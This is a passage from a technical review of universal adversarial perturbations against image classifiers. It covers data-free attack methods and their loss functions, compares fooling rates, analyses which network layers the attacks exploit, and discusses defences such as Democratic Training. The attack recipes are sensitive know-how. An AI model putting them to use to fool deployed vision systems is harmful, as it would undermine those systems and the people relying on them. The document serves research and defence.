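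Because the loss doesn't refer to classes or labels, they could run it unchanged on noise or on real training images. This gives a fairly clean measure of what the images add:

| Network | Perturbation alone | With range prior | With training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% |
| VGG-F | 85.96% | 91.81% | 92.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% |
| VGG-16 | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% |
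| VGG-19 | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78% | 37.30% | 66.68% |

On average, the range prior adds about 12 percentage points and real images add another 12. Noise of the right brightness and spread contains no objects, edges or textures, yet it provides more than two thirds of the total improvement for VGG-19, though only a fifth for ResNet-152.

The same loss also works on networks that don't classify whole images. Mopuri and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. The usual score for this task measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. A perturbation computed with the range prior lowered the score from 46.21 to 10.37, while a random one lowered it only to 45.72.

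### Images recovered from the classifier

Noise has the brightness of a photograph but lacks its content. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses the classifier to generate synthetic images, called class impressions, that supply this content. The procedure starts from noise and alters it to increase the logit of a chosen class, such as "squirrel monkey". It uses the logit instead of the probability because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall, which tends to produce poor images.

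While synthesizing an image, the program repeatedly rotates, rescales and crops it slightly and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. It stops when the classifier's confidence reaches a randomly chosen value between 55% and 99%, which gives a mixture of easy and difficult examples. Ten impressions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes make 10,000 images, the same as the number of photographs in the 2016 experiments.

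With these substitutes, the attack can aim directly at a change of class. If c is the class that the network gives an impression x, the loss is

L = −log(1 − p_c(x + δ))

where p_c is the network's probability for class c. The loss is about 4.6 when the network is still 99% confident in the original class and 0.1 when its confidence has fallen to 10%. The researchers used this loss to train a second network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation. An additional term rewards differences between the perturbations, so the attacker can generate many of them.

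The fooling rate was 71.59% on VGG-16 and 60.72% on ResNet-152, roughly 25 and 31 points higher than for Fast Feature Fool. The average over six networks was still about 8 points below the 2016 algorithm's, and nearly half of this gap came from ResNet-152.

The researchers describe the learned parameters as the model's memory of its training. The impressions are good evidence for a limited version of this idea. Images for "squirrel monkey" that started from different noise developed different patterns, all relevant to that class. The noise contains no information about monkeys, so the patterns must come from the network, which can only have learned them from its training photographs. In an untrained network, the same procedure could also produce an input that scores high on one of the outputs, but nothing would connect that output with monkeys.

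Anyone with the model can therefore recover traces of the training data from its weights. These impressions show what a class looks like but are not copies of individual photographs. Yin and colleagues later recovered more by also using the averages stored in the model's batch normalisation layers.

The fooling rates are weaker evidence of such traces than the images themselves. A perturbation computed on class impressions works on real photographs, but later attacks reached higher rates on VGG-16 with artificial images containing no class information. So an attack can succeed without reconstructing anything about the training data, as long as its input puts the network into a suitable state.

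### Better objectives and better artificial images

Later methods changed the loss, the artificial input, or both. A 2019 method, prior-driven uncertainty approximation (PD-UA), is designed to make the network uncertain. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), it increases the number of units that are reliably active in each convolutional layer. It estimates this number by running the network with random units switched off. A second term steers the perturbation towards a texture. On VGG-16, the fooling rate was 53.09%, and adding a range prior (noise of realistic brightness) raised it to 70.69%. On ResNet-152, the range prior lowered the rate from 53.51% to 46.39%.

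Zhang and colleagues made a larger change in 2021, replacing the activations of the inner layers with the logits. Their loss is the cosine similarity between the logits k of the artificial image with and without the perturbation:

L = k(x)·k(x + δ) / (‖k(x)‖ ‖k(x + δ)‖)

Suppose an image has the logits 9 for cat and 13 for dog. A perturbation that doubles both logits leaves the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed logits at 1, so the attack gains nothing from it. Swapping the two logits changes the class and lowers the similarity to about 0.94. The loss, which needs no labels, therefore rewards changes in the logits' relative sizes.

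Zhang and colleagues combined this loss with jigsaw images, artificial pictures designed to be locally smooth and to mix coarse and fine patterns, as photographs do. They also tried it with simpler inputs. The average fooling rate over five networks was 61.4% with uniform noise, 67.9% with Gaussian noise, 79.4% with jigsaw images of a single coarseness, and 84.1% when the coarseness varied.

The benefit depended heavily on the network. On GoogLeNet, jigsaw images reached 87.6%, compared with 48.7% for Gaussian noise and 90.5% for real training images, so a few statistical properties of photographs could replace almost everything the real images contributed. On ResNet-152, jigsaw images reached 65.4%, compared with 90.2% for real images, so the jigsaw images still lacked something important.

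Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), returned to the activations and dealt with a blind spot in the earlier losses. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative value, so a loss based on its output gets no signal from a unit that is slightly below zero. If a unit is at −0.2, a small change to the perturbation leaves its activation at zero and the gradient ignores it, even though the unit could easily become active. Liu and colleagues therefore look at the values before the ReLU and maximise

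Σᵢ log‖C₊ᵢ‖ − α Σᵢ log‖C₋ᵢ‖

where C₊ᵢ contains the positive values of layer i, C₋ᵢ the negative ones, and α sets the balance between the two sums. Reducing the size of the negative values moves the unit from −0.2 towards zero. Once it becomes positive, the first sum increases it further. For perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, including the negative values improved the fooling rate by about 8 to 18 points. The sums usually leave out the later layers.

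The attack also changes its artificial images during the computation, starting with simple noise and jigsaw pictures and moving on to more complex ones. The optimisation has difficulty converging if the complex pictures come first.

### The perturbation as a source of images

The next source of image-like content was the perturbation itself. Lee and colleagues noticed that the network assigns different parts of one UAP to different classes. DenseNet-121 classified a whole perturbation computed on it as "safe", but classified cropped regions of that perturbation as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their 2025 method, PSP-UAP, uses such regions in place of photographs.

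At each step, the program adds the current perturbation to random noise, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges each to full size. It adds the perturbation to each piece again, rotates, rescales or shuffles the result, and adjusts the perturbation to increase the activations of the convolutional layers. The artificial images change as the perturbation develops. Their patterns ultimately come from the network, as with class impressions, but the attacker doesn't need to synthesise images in a separate stage.

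Some pieces are easier to fool than others, so the method gives each piece a weight

w = 1 / D(P‖Q)

where P and Q are the network's class probabilities without and with the perturbation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A piece whose probabilities have barely changed gets a large weight. The published loss places this weight inside a logarithm, where a fixed weight would only add a constant and have no effect on the gradient. The experiments do show an effect, so the program presumably applies the weight differently.

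Image-like content also affects whether transforming the input helps. Rotating, rescaling and shuffling the input improved the attack when the input contained pieces of the perturbation, but the same changes made TRM-UAP worse when Lee and colleagues applied them to its random noise. This is probably because rotating noise only produces more noise, whereas a rotated texture can activate different filters.

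### Results with and without images

The table compares these attacks at the usual limit of 10 per pixel, on networks trained on ImageNet. It includes AT-UAP, a 2022 method that applies per-image attacks to random noise. The last three rows show attacks that use real images. The attacks from 2016 to 2018 used CaffeNet instead of AlexNet.

| Attack and input | Year | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
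|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopuri and Garg, perturbation alone | 2017 | 80.92% | 47.10% | 43.62% | – | 56.44% |
| Mopuri and colleagues, range prior | 2018 | 87.02% | 63.08% | 64.67% | 37.30% | 71.44% |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, class impressions | 2018 | 89.04% | 71.59% | 72.84% | 60.72% | 75.28% |
| PD-UA, range prior | 2019 | – | 70.69% | 64.98% | 46.39% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, jigsaw images | 2021 | 91.07% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% | 87.57% |
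| AT-UAP, random noise | 2022 | 96.66% | 94.50% | 92.85% | 73.15% | 82.60% |
| Liu and colleagues, noise and jigsaw images | 2023 | 93.53% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 67.46% | 85.32% |
| Lee and colleagues, noise and pieces of the UAP | 2025 | 91.77% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 85.65% | 81.43% |
| 2016 algorithm, 10,000 images | 2016 | 93.3% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| SGA, 500 images | 2023 | 93.03% | 89.83% | 88.70% | 52.12% | 68.33% |
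| SGA, full training data | 2023 | 97.43% | 98.36% | 97.69% | 94.04% | 92.12% |

The best data-free result for each network trails SGA with the full training data by about 1 point on AlexNet, 2 on VGG-16, 3 on VGG-19, 5 on GoogLeNet and 8 on ResNet-152. No single method achieves all of these results. PSP-UAP has the highest average of the data-free attacks but ranks fourth among them on GoogLeNet.

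The steady rise in fooling rates over time partly reflects differences in how each group ran its experiments. Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in the same set-up as their own method, TRM-UAP. GD-UAP then fooled VGG-16 on 90.01% of images, compared with 63.08% in the 2018 paper, but its rate on GoogLeNet fell from 71.44% to 45.87%. This explains why later papers give different figures for GD-UAP. TRM-UAP beats the new run by only 4 points on VGG-16, but by 21 on ResNet-152 and 39 on GoogLeNet. On the VGG networks, the original method of exciting the layers was already more effective than its first results suggested.

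Weng and colleagues compared several losses in one set-up with 20,000 real ImageNet images. The activation loss fooled VGG-16 on 95.81% of images and the cosine loss on 97.31%. On ResNet-50, the figures were 78.48% and 94.75%. Since the activation loss trails well behind on ResNet-50 even with real images, part of the data-free attacks' difficulty with residual networks comes from the loss itself. Weng and colleagues suspect that the skip connections are responsible.

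Real images can also lose their advantage when the attacker targets a different network from the one used to compute the perturbation. Lee and colleagues found that PSP-UAP perturbations computed on ResNet-152 fooled the four other networks in the table on an average of 77.7% of images, compared with 69.1% for SGA with the full training data. For perturbations computed on GoogLeNet, SGA was slightly ahead, at 71.8% against 70.1%. Some of the benefit SGA gets from photographs therefore seems to be specific to the network used to compute the perturbation.

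### How many photographs are worth having

How well an attack works with a few hundred photographs depends greatly on how it uses them. Yan and Tian list four attacks that each had 500 images. The 2016 algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 25.29% of images, GAP (which trains a generator network) on 70.40%, SPGD (a gradient method) on 81.70%, and SGA on 89.83%. SGA with 500 images still does worse than PSP-UAP on every network in the table except AlexNet.

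Zhang and colleagues used the cosine loss to train perturbations on only 64 photographs, and these fooled VGG-16 on 96.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 91.8%. With 32 photographs, the rates were 93.5% and 91.8%. Other methods had done much worse with similar numbers of images. GD-UAP reached 72.8% on VGG-16 with 49 images, and the singular vector method of Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 52% with 64.

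Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier methods to overfitting, in which the perturbation adapts to details of the few images available. To counter this, they randomly rotated, cropped and flipped the photographs. This often makes the main object unrecognisable, which would be a problem for a loss that depends on the correct label. The cosine loss compares only the network's own outputs, so it can still use these images.

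On VGG-16, the best data-free attack is about as effective as one that uses a few dozen photographs and the cosine loss. On ResNet-50, PSP-UAP reached 77.60% and TRM-UAP 73.26%, well below the 91.8% that Zhang and colleagues achieved with 32 photographs. The groups may have used different copies of ResNet-50, but a 14-point difference is large.

Weng and colleagues also found that the number of images made little difference when they attacked ResNet-50 using a loss that lowers the probability of the original class. Fooling rates stayed high with only 100 images, whether they optimised the perturbation directly or used a generator network. The same was true of perturbations targeting the class "grey owl".

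Thirty-two photographs can show at most 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet a perturbation made from them works on images from nearly all the classes. The photographs can't supply information about the other 968 or more classes, so that information must already be in the model. They seem to provide a realistic background, which activates roughly the same units that photographs normally do. The success of jigsaw images on GoogLeNet also fits this explanation.

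Weng and colleagues conclude that UAPs depend mainly on the model's architecture and are "agnostic to the input data". The experiment supports the second claim for attack images, but it kept the architecture and training data fixed, so it can't show what either contributes.

### Where real images come in anyway

Several of the data-free methods use real images to decide when to stop or which perturbation to keep, though not to calculate how the perturbation should change. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the perturbation to save. Mopuri and colleagues tested theirs every 200 to 400 steps on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset unrelated to ImageNet, and stopped when the fooling rate no longer improved. Liu and colleagues also used a substitute dataset to check for convergence. Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm has no such check and runs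 for a fixed number of steps.

Real images can also influence the settings. Liu and colleagues chose α and the share of layers separately for each network. In PSP-UAP, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set to choose the ranges for rotation, rescaling and shuffling, and the number of pieces per step. They also chose the share of layers and a weighting parameter for each network by comparing fooling rates, and measuring those rates requires images.

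At least one of these choices has little effect. When Lee and colleagues used the same weighting parameter for every network, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell only from 85.65% to 84.85%. The effect of the stopping rules is harder to judge. A set of 1,000 images can only be used to choose the best of perhaps a few dozen candidates that the optimisation has already found, so these images alone can't explain the high rates on VGG-16. They could, however, explain differences of a point or two between methods.

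The images matter more for how realistic the attack is. Mopuri and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has 1,000 unrelated photographs for the stopping test, but an attacker with that many has little reason to compute the perturbation on noise. The cosine loss needs only 32 photographs if they come from ImageNet, and Weng and colleagues obtained similar fooling rates from COCO and ImageNet photographs.

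## Which layers carry the exploited features

Some researchers look for the layers from which an attacker can best compute a UAP, and others for the depth at which its effect becomes visible in the activations. A defender wants to know which layers have to change before the perturbation stops working. These may be different layers. For example, a perturbation could slightly disturb the edge detectors in the fourth layer and outweigh the photograph's effect on the activations only in the fourteenth, and retraining a layer in between might be enough to stop it.

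An attack on a layer depends on the weights of that layer and every layer before it, but not on any later weights. For example, the Jacobian of the tenth layer with respect to the pixels depends on the weights of all ten layers. If an attack on an early layer succeeds, the attacker therefore doesn't need the later weights, whereas the weakness behind a successful attack on a late layer could be in any layer up to that one.

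### The direction that most disturbs a layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets choose one layer i and look for the perturbation ε that changes its output the most. On image x, they approximate this change by Jᵢ(x)ε, where Jᵢ(x) is the layer's Jacobian. To find one perturbation for many images, they add up the changes over 64 photographs and maximise

Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)ε‖_q^q

with no entry of ε larger than 10. The number q determines how the changes in individual outputs count. With q = 2, the expression is the sum of squared changes. With a larger q, the outputs that change most count for more. Khrulkov and Oseledets used q = 10 in their main experiments.

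Storing the full matrix for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, so they use a version of the power method, which only needs to multiply vectors by the matrix:

1. Multiply the current perturbation by each image's Jacobian to predict how the layer's outputs will change.
2. Raise the size of each change to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply the results by the transposed Jacobians, which traces the changes back to the pixels, and add them up over the images.
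4. Set each pixel of the perturbation to 10 or −10, according to the sign of its total, and repeat.

The first layer of the three-pixel network computes h₁ = x₁ − x₃ and h₂ = 2x₂ + x₃, followed by a ReLU. Both units are active on the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), but only the second is active on (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). With q = 2 and a starting perturbation of (−1, 0.5, −0.5), the predicted changes in the layer's output are (−0.5, 0.5) for the first image and (0, 0.5) for the second. Traced back to the pixels, these become (−0.5, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5), which add up to (−0.5, 2, 1.5). The signs are (−1, 1, 1), and another round gives the same signs, so the search is finished. The second image has no influence on the first pixel's sign because the only unit that depends on that pixel is off for that image. The attacker therefore learns from the images which units are usually active.

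The opposite vector, (1, −1, −1), disturbs the layer just as much, and the method gives no way to choose between the two. The choice matters in this network because (1, −1, −1) lowers the lead of class 1 and (−1, 1, 1) raises it. Like IntriUAP, the method doesn't use the difference between the classes.

### Early layers and edge patterns

For VGG-16 and VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets list four consecutive layers, with the singular value of each (the largest change they found, for a perturbation with entries of at most 1) and the fooling rate of the resulting perturbation:

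| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling rate | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

The best layer in both networks is block2_pool, a pooling layer after the fourth convolutional layer. It also has the smallest singular value of the four layers. On ResNet-50, the first convolutional layer gave the best result, a fooling rate of 44%, with a singular value of 60. A layer in the last stage had a singular value of 139 but a fooling rate of only 34%.

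A larger singular value therefore doesn't ensure a higher fooling rate. If the weights and constants of one ReLU layer are multiplied by 10 and the weights of the next layer are divided by 10, the network gives the same answers, but the first layer's singular value is ten times as large. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest defending a network by penalising large Jacobians in the early layers during training. But training could reduce this penalty by scaling down an early layer and scaling up a later one, without making the network more robust.

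They also report that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet-50, which roughly matches the order of the fooling rates. But in the four layers above, every value for VGG-16 is larger than the corresponding value for VGG-19.

They conclude that layers near the input seem to give better perturbations than layers near the output. The table supports this only weakly, because all four layers are among the first seven convolutional layers and the fooling rate varies irregularly between them. On ResNet-50, the layer in the last stage and one near the start, activation_8, both reached 34%.

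The perturbations' appearance is better evidence for the role of early layers. Several closely resemble images that other researchers had synthesised to activate units in an early GoogLeNet layer that detects edges. Adding the VGG-19 perturbation to a photograph produced many new edges. The same perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed from those networks' own weights did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most networks learn to detect edges whatever their design, so a pattern full of false edges fools many of them.

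Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, searched for the best layer more systematically. They tried layers throughout each network, computing the perturbations on 256 images and using another 5,000 to choose the best layer. They used the same objective but allowed the perturbation to change only 5% of the pixels. In each round of computing a perturbation, the program keeps the entries with the largest totals and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries in later rounds.

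The most effective layer was in the seventh of 33 residual blocks in ResNet-101, the seventh of 50 in ResNet-152, and the ninth of 33 in Wide ResNet-101. Lower layers were generally more effective in the other networks too, including two vision transformers, where the first encoder layer worked best.

The sparse perturbations fooled the three ResNets on 94% to 95% of images, but each affected pixel could change by up to 255, the full range. This can make the perturbation several times as long as a UAP with the usual budget, so the rates aren't comparable. Kuvshinova and colleagues also ran the original dense attack at the usual budget, again searching for the best layer. It fooled ResNet-101 on 50.1% of images and ResNet-152 on 35.9%. An early layer may be the best single target, but attacking only one layer gives a fairly weak perturbation.

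### How much of the network an attacker needs

Attacks that combine many layers are stronger, and two of them show how much the later layers add. TRM-UAP, the data-free attack of Liu and colleagues, increases the positive values before each ReLU and reduces the negative ones, but leaves out the deeper layers. Liu and colleagues varied the share of layers in steps of 10% and chose these settings, counting from the input:

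| Network | Layers used for positive values | Layers used for negative values |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% |
| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% |

They argue that early layers detect generic patterns, while deep layers respond to specific ones that are less useful for a universal attack. The settings for ResNet-152 seem to fit this well, but 30% of that network is about 45 layers, more than twice the depth of VGG-19. For the VGG networks, the attack worked best with most of the layers included, so "early" means something different in each network.

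Yan and Tian ran a similar test with IntriUAP, which aligns the perturbation with the top singular vectors of the weight matrices. They computed it from only the first part of each network:

| Network | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.35% | 90.01% | 92.77% | 94.03% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.65% | 56.20% | 59.81% | 60.43% |
| VGG-19 | 73.51% | 78.62% | 91.31% | 92.28% |
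| VGG-16 | 57.95% | 67.10% | 91.49% | 93.40% |

According to the paper's abstract, the success rate falls "by only 4%" when the attacker has half of the linear layers. This is correct for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, where the rate falls by about 4 percentage points. But it falls by 14 points for VGG-19 and 26 for VGG-16, and the average drop over the four networks is 12 points.

Yan and Tian describe the percentages as shares of the linear layers in one place and as shares of the parameters in another. The percentages are more likely shares of the layers. In VGG-16, one fully connected layer holds about three quarters of all parameters, and the convolutional layers before it hold only about a tenth. If the percentages were shares of the parameters, the first 25%, 50% and 75% would all end inside that layer and contain the same complete layers, so the three fooling rates should hardly differ.

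If the percentages refer to layers, half of VGG-16 is the first 8 weight layers and three quarters is the first 12. Adding layers 9 to 12 raised the fooling rate by 24 points, while adding the last four raised it by 2. This agrees with TRM-UAP, which worked best on VGG-16 with roughly the first three quarters of the layers.

The results for the early layers also agree with those of Khrulkov and Oseledets. IntriUAP fooled VGG-16 on 58% of images using the first quarter of the network (four layers), and Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack on the pooling layer at the same depth reached 52%. The first few layers of VGG-16 therefore contain enough information to fool the network on more than half of images, but an attacker needs the middle layers to get above 90%.

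### Where the effect becomes visible

To find out where a perturbation takes over, Ye and colleagues tracked their dominant patterns through the ReLU layers of VGG-19. In each layer, they compared the response to the perturbed photograph with the responses to the photograph alone and the pattern alone. They used structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures.

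Averaged over 10,000 test images, the similarity to the photograph fell with depth and the similarity to the pattern rose. By the sixteenth ReLU layer, at the end of the convolutional part of the network, the features already depended mostly on the pattern. The fully connected layers use these features to choose the class.

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* uses a different measure, the entropy of a layer's activations. It first turns the activations a₁, a₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1, and then computes

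H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

A low entropy means a few units account for most of the total. Four units with activations of 1 each have an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. If one of them rises to 5, the entropy falls to about 0.26.

The researchers measured entropy at six depths of a ResNet-50 for images with and without a targeted UAP. In the shallow layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropies. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower values, but the two groups overlapped. In the deep layers, the groups separated clearly, and the entropy of the perturbed images was close to that of the UAP alone. The researchers found similar results in their other networks and concluded that a few features of the UAP dominate the prediction.

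The increase with depth is partly an artifact of the measure. ResNet-50 has 802,816 activations at the end of its second stage, so the entropy there can't exceed log 802,816 ≈ 13.60. Clean and perturbed images both had values of about 13.58. With so many units, most of them weakly active, the entropy stays near its maximum for almost any input and could easily fail to reflect a disturbance in a few thousand edge detectors.

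The last pooling layer has only 2,048 activations, so their entropy can be at most 7.62. It was 7.1 for clean images, as if about 1,200 units were equally active, and 5.62 for images with a UAP, as if about 280 were.

A figure from Liu and colleagues also suggests that UAPs disturb the early layers more than the entropy implies. They plotted the output of a shallow VGG-19 layer for one photograph under different attacks. UAPs distorted that output severely, and much more than a perturbation computed for that photograph alone.

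Low entropy is also not necessary for a UAP to work. In an appendix, the Democratic Training researchers computed UAPs on ResNet-50 with an extra term in the loss that discourages a drop in entropy:

| Weight of the entropy term | Entropy of perturbed images | Share sent to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.62 | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.35 | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 75.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.16 | 69.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.43 | 56.8% |

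With a weight of 0.5, the entropy was almost the same as for clean images, and the attack was just as successful. Strong concentration on a few units is therefore a common side effect of UAPs on this network, but it is not how they change the class.

### Counting active features

Activations of individual units may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a network can represent a feature, such as a certain texture, by a combination of units. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

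On ordinary inputs only a few features are active and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features at once so that their interference adds up. For example, if the direction for "dog" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, activating each of them by 0.2 increases the apparent "dog" activation by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even with no dog in the image.

Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

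The researchers couldn't control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a sum of a small number of learned features. They then counted the active features on 100,000 images per condition, comparing clean images with images attacked using FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and PGD, which takes many.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
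|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| layer1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| layer2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| layer3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| layer4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

PGD activates slightly more features than usual in the early layers and almost three times as many in the last stage. For FGSM, the increase is largest in the first layers and nearly disappears by the last. The increase therefore does not grow with depth for all adversarial perturbations. Such growth may depend on the attack having many steps to coordinate the disturbances in successive layers.

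These attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, so they can exploit interference between features that happen to be active in that image. A UAP has to rely on interference that occurs on most images, so the counts are not evidence about UAPs.

The counts and the entropy results can both be true of the same layer, even though PGD activates more features in the last stage while a UAP concentrates the activity in fewer units. If one feature becomes very strong and 200 others become weakly active, the number of active features rises and the entropy falls. An autoencoder trained on clean images may also need more features to describe activations that no clean image produces. Counting active features under a UAP would show whether the two results differ.

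### Which layers have to change

Retraining only the last layers doesn't remove the sensitivity. Ye and colleagues took a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers fixed, and retrained the fully connected layers to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The new network was 87.02% accurate. They then added the dominant pattern they had computed on the original network.

The new network classified 99.99% of the perturbed images as "frog". The fooling rate was 89.47%, close to the maximum of about 90%, since roughly a tenth of the images were already frogs. The original network had classified the same pattern as "common iguana". The convolutional layers therefore make one class dominant, and the fully connected layers determine which label it gets. The pattern is also useful against private models, because many developers retrain only the last layers of a public network. However,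 Ye and colleagues retrained the layers for a new task, not to resist the attack, so the experiment doesn't rule out that final layers trained to resist it could help.

Democratic Training is aimed at resistance. It uses clean images amounting to at most 5% of the training set and needs neither a UAP nor the attacker's target class. For each batch of images, the method does the following:

1. Change the pixels of each image in several small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, usually the last pooling layer, while keeping the change within the budget.
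2. Compute the classification loss on these low-entropy images and on the clean ones, using the correct labels for both.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce a weighted average of the two losses.

The network has to learn to classify an image correctly even when a few features are unusually strong. Across seven networks, the share of images that a targeted UAP sent to the target class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on the perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. The repair took 7 to 36 minutes per network. It also worked against UAPs from four other attacks, including SGA, whose average success rate fell from 79.0% to 2.9%.

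Some networks remained weaker than these averages suggest. The repaired VGG-19 classified only 43.1% of perturbed images correctly, although the UAP sent just 7.7% to its target class. The network assigned many of the rest to other wrong classes.

These tests used perturbations computed before the repair. When the researchers computed new targeted UAPs on six repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6%, compared with 77% before the repair, and ranged from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on ShuffleNetV2. The repair therefore removes much of the sensitivity but leaves enough for an attacker with the repaired weights to exploit. The 2016 retraining achieved less, since newly computed UAPs still fooled VGG-F on more than three quarters of images, although those UAPs were untargeted, and an untargeted attack is easier.

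The repair measures entropy in a deep layer, but the layers it fixes may be elsewhere, because the loss depends on every weight in the network and step 3 adjusts the weights without singling out any layer. The early layers may have become less sensitive to the pattern, or the later ones may no longer respond to it. Repairing a network repeatedly, each time with all but one group of layers frozen, would show which changes are necessary.

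The researchers also tested two defences that limit the size of deep feature vectors, but these did little to stop targeted UAPs, which still succeeded on 55.9% and 62.3% of images. Both defences were designed for visible patches, not for faint patterns over the whole image. Even so, the result suggests that a UAP's deep features fool the model through their direction as well as their size, which fits the finding that UAPs can work without lowering the entropy.

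### Early entry and late dominance

One possible explanation is that a UAP enters the network through the early edge and texture detectors and gradually displaces the photograph in later layers. The most direct evidence that these two effects are connected comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues on VGG-16. They computed one UAP from the first 80% of the layers and another from the last 20%. The network classified the first UAP on its own as "theater curtain", which was also the most common class among images with that UAP added. It classified the second UAP on its own as "obelisk", but the most common class among images with that UAP added was "brass".

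So the perturbation that targeted the earlier layers dominated the output, and the one that targeted only the last layers did not. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that shallow layers are important. But the first 80% includes most of VGG-16's middle layers, and the IntriUAP results suggest that those middle layers matter a great deal in this network. Comparing the first 20% with the last 20% would be fairer.

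A UAP's signal can also come to dominate gradually without any layer having a special role. A UAP with the usual budget is about 4% as large as an average image. Suppose that each of 16 layers amplifies the UAP's signal 1.3 times as much as the image's. After eight layers, the UAP's signal is a third as strong as the image's. After twelve the two are nearly equal, and after sixteen the UAP's is 2.7 times as strong. Dominance would become visible only in the last few layers, even though every layer had contributed equally.

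The evidence that the disturbance enters early is strongest for VGG networks, where the attacks on early layers, the edge-like patterns and the trace by Ye and colleagues all support it. The evidence is weaker for residual networks. The sparse attack and TRM-UAP both worked best using the first third of ResNet-152 or less, but on ResNet-50 the original singular vector attack did no better with the early layer activation_8 than with a layer in the last stage. Skip connections also carry early signals directly to later layers, so it is harder to tell where a disturbance entered.

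Researchers could test the account by giving the network perturbed images, replacing some of its activations with those from the clean images, and counting how many predictions return to the original class. They would have to restore only selected features, such as the edge detectors in an early layer. In a network without skip connections, restoring an entire layer would always undo the attack, because the later layers receive no other input. If restoring a few edge detectors corrected most predictions and restoring the same number of other early features did not, that would be good evidence that UAPs act through edge detectors.

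## What the training data puts into the weights

Photographs contain many faint patterns that people never notice but that a classifier can learn to use to choose the right class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations work by reversing these patterns. On this view, a network is vulnerable because it learned real patterns in its training photographs. Their evidence came from perturbations computed for single images, and when another group applied the same test to UAPs, the result was much weaker.

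### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to agree with the label;
- f is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst perturbation δ within the budget to each image;
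- f is a non-robust feature if it is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose that cats average 2 on one measurement and 0.1 on another, while dogs average −2 and −0.1. Within each class, the large measurement has a variance of 4 and the faint one a variance of 0.01. After scaling, both have a usefulness of about 0.71. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.2, the large one's usefulness falls to 0.64. The faint one's usefulness falls to −0.71, so it now points to the wrong class.

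Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two measurements. If they are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score 0.5x₁ + 10x₂. A positive score means cat, and the average cat scores 2. Subtracting 0.2 from both measurements lowers the score by 2.1, so the classifier labels the average cat a dog. The faint measurement accounts for 2.0 of that drop.

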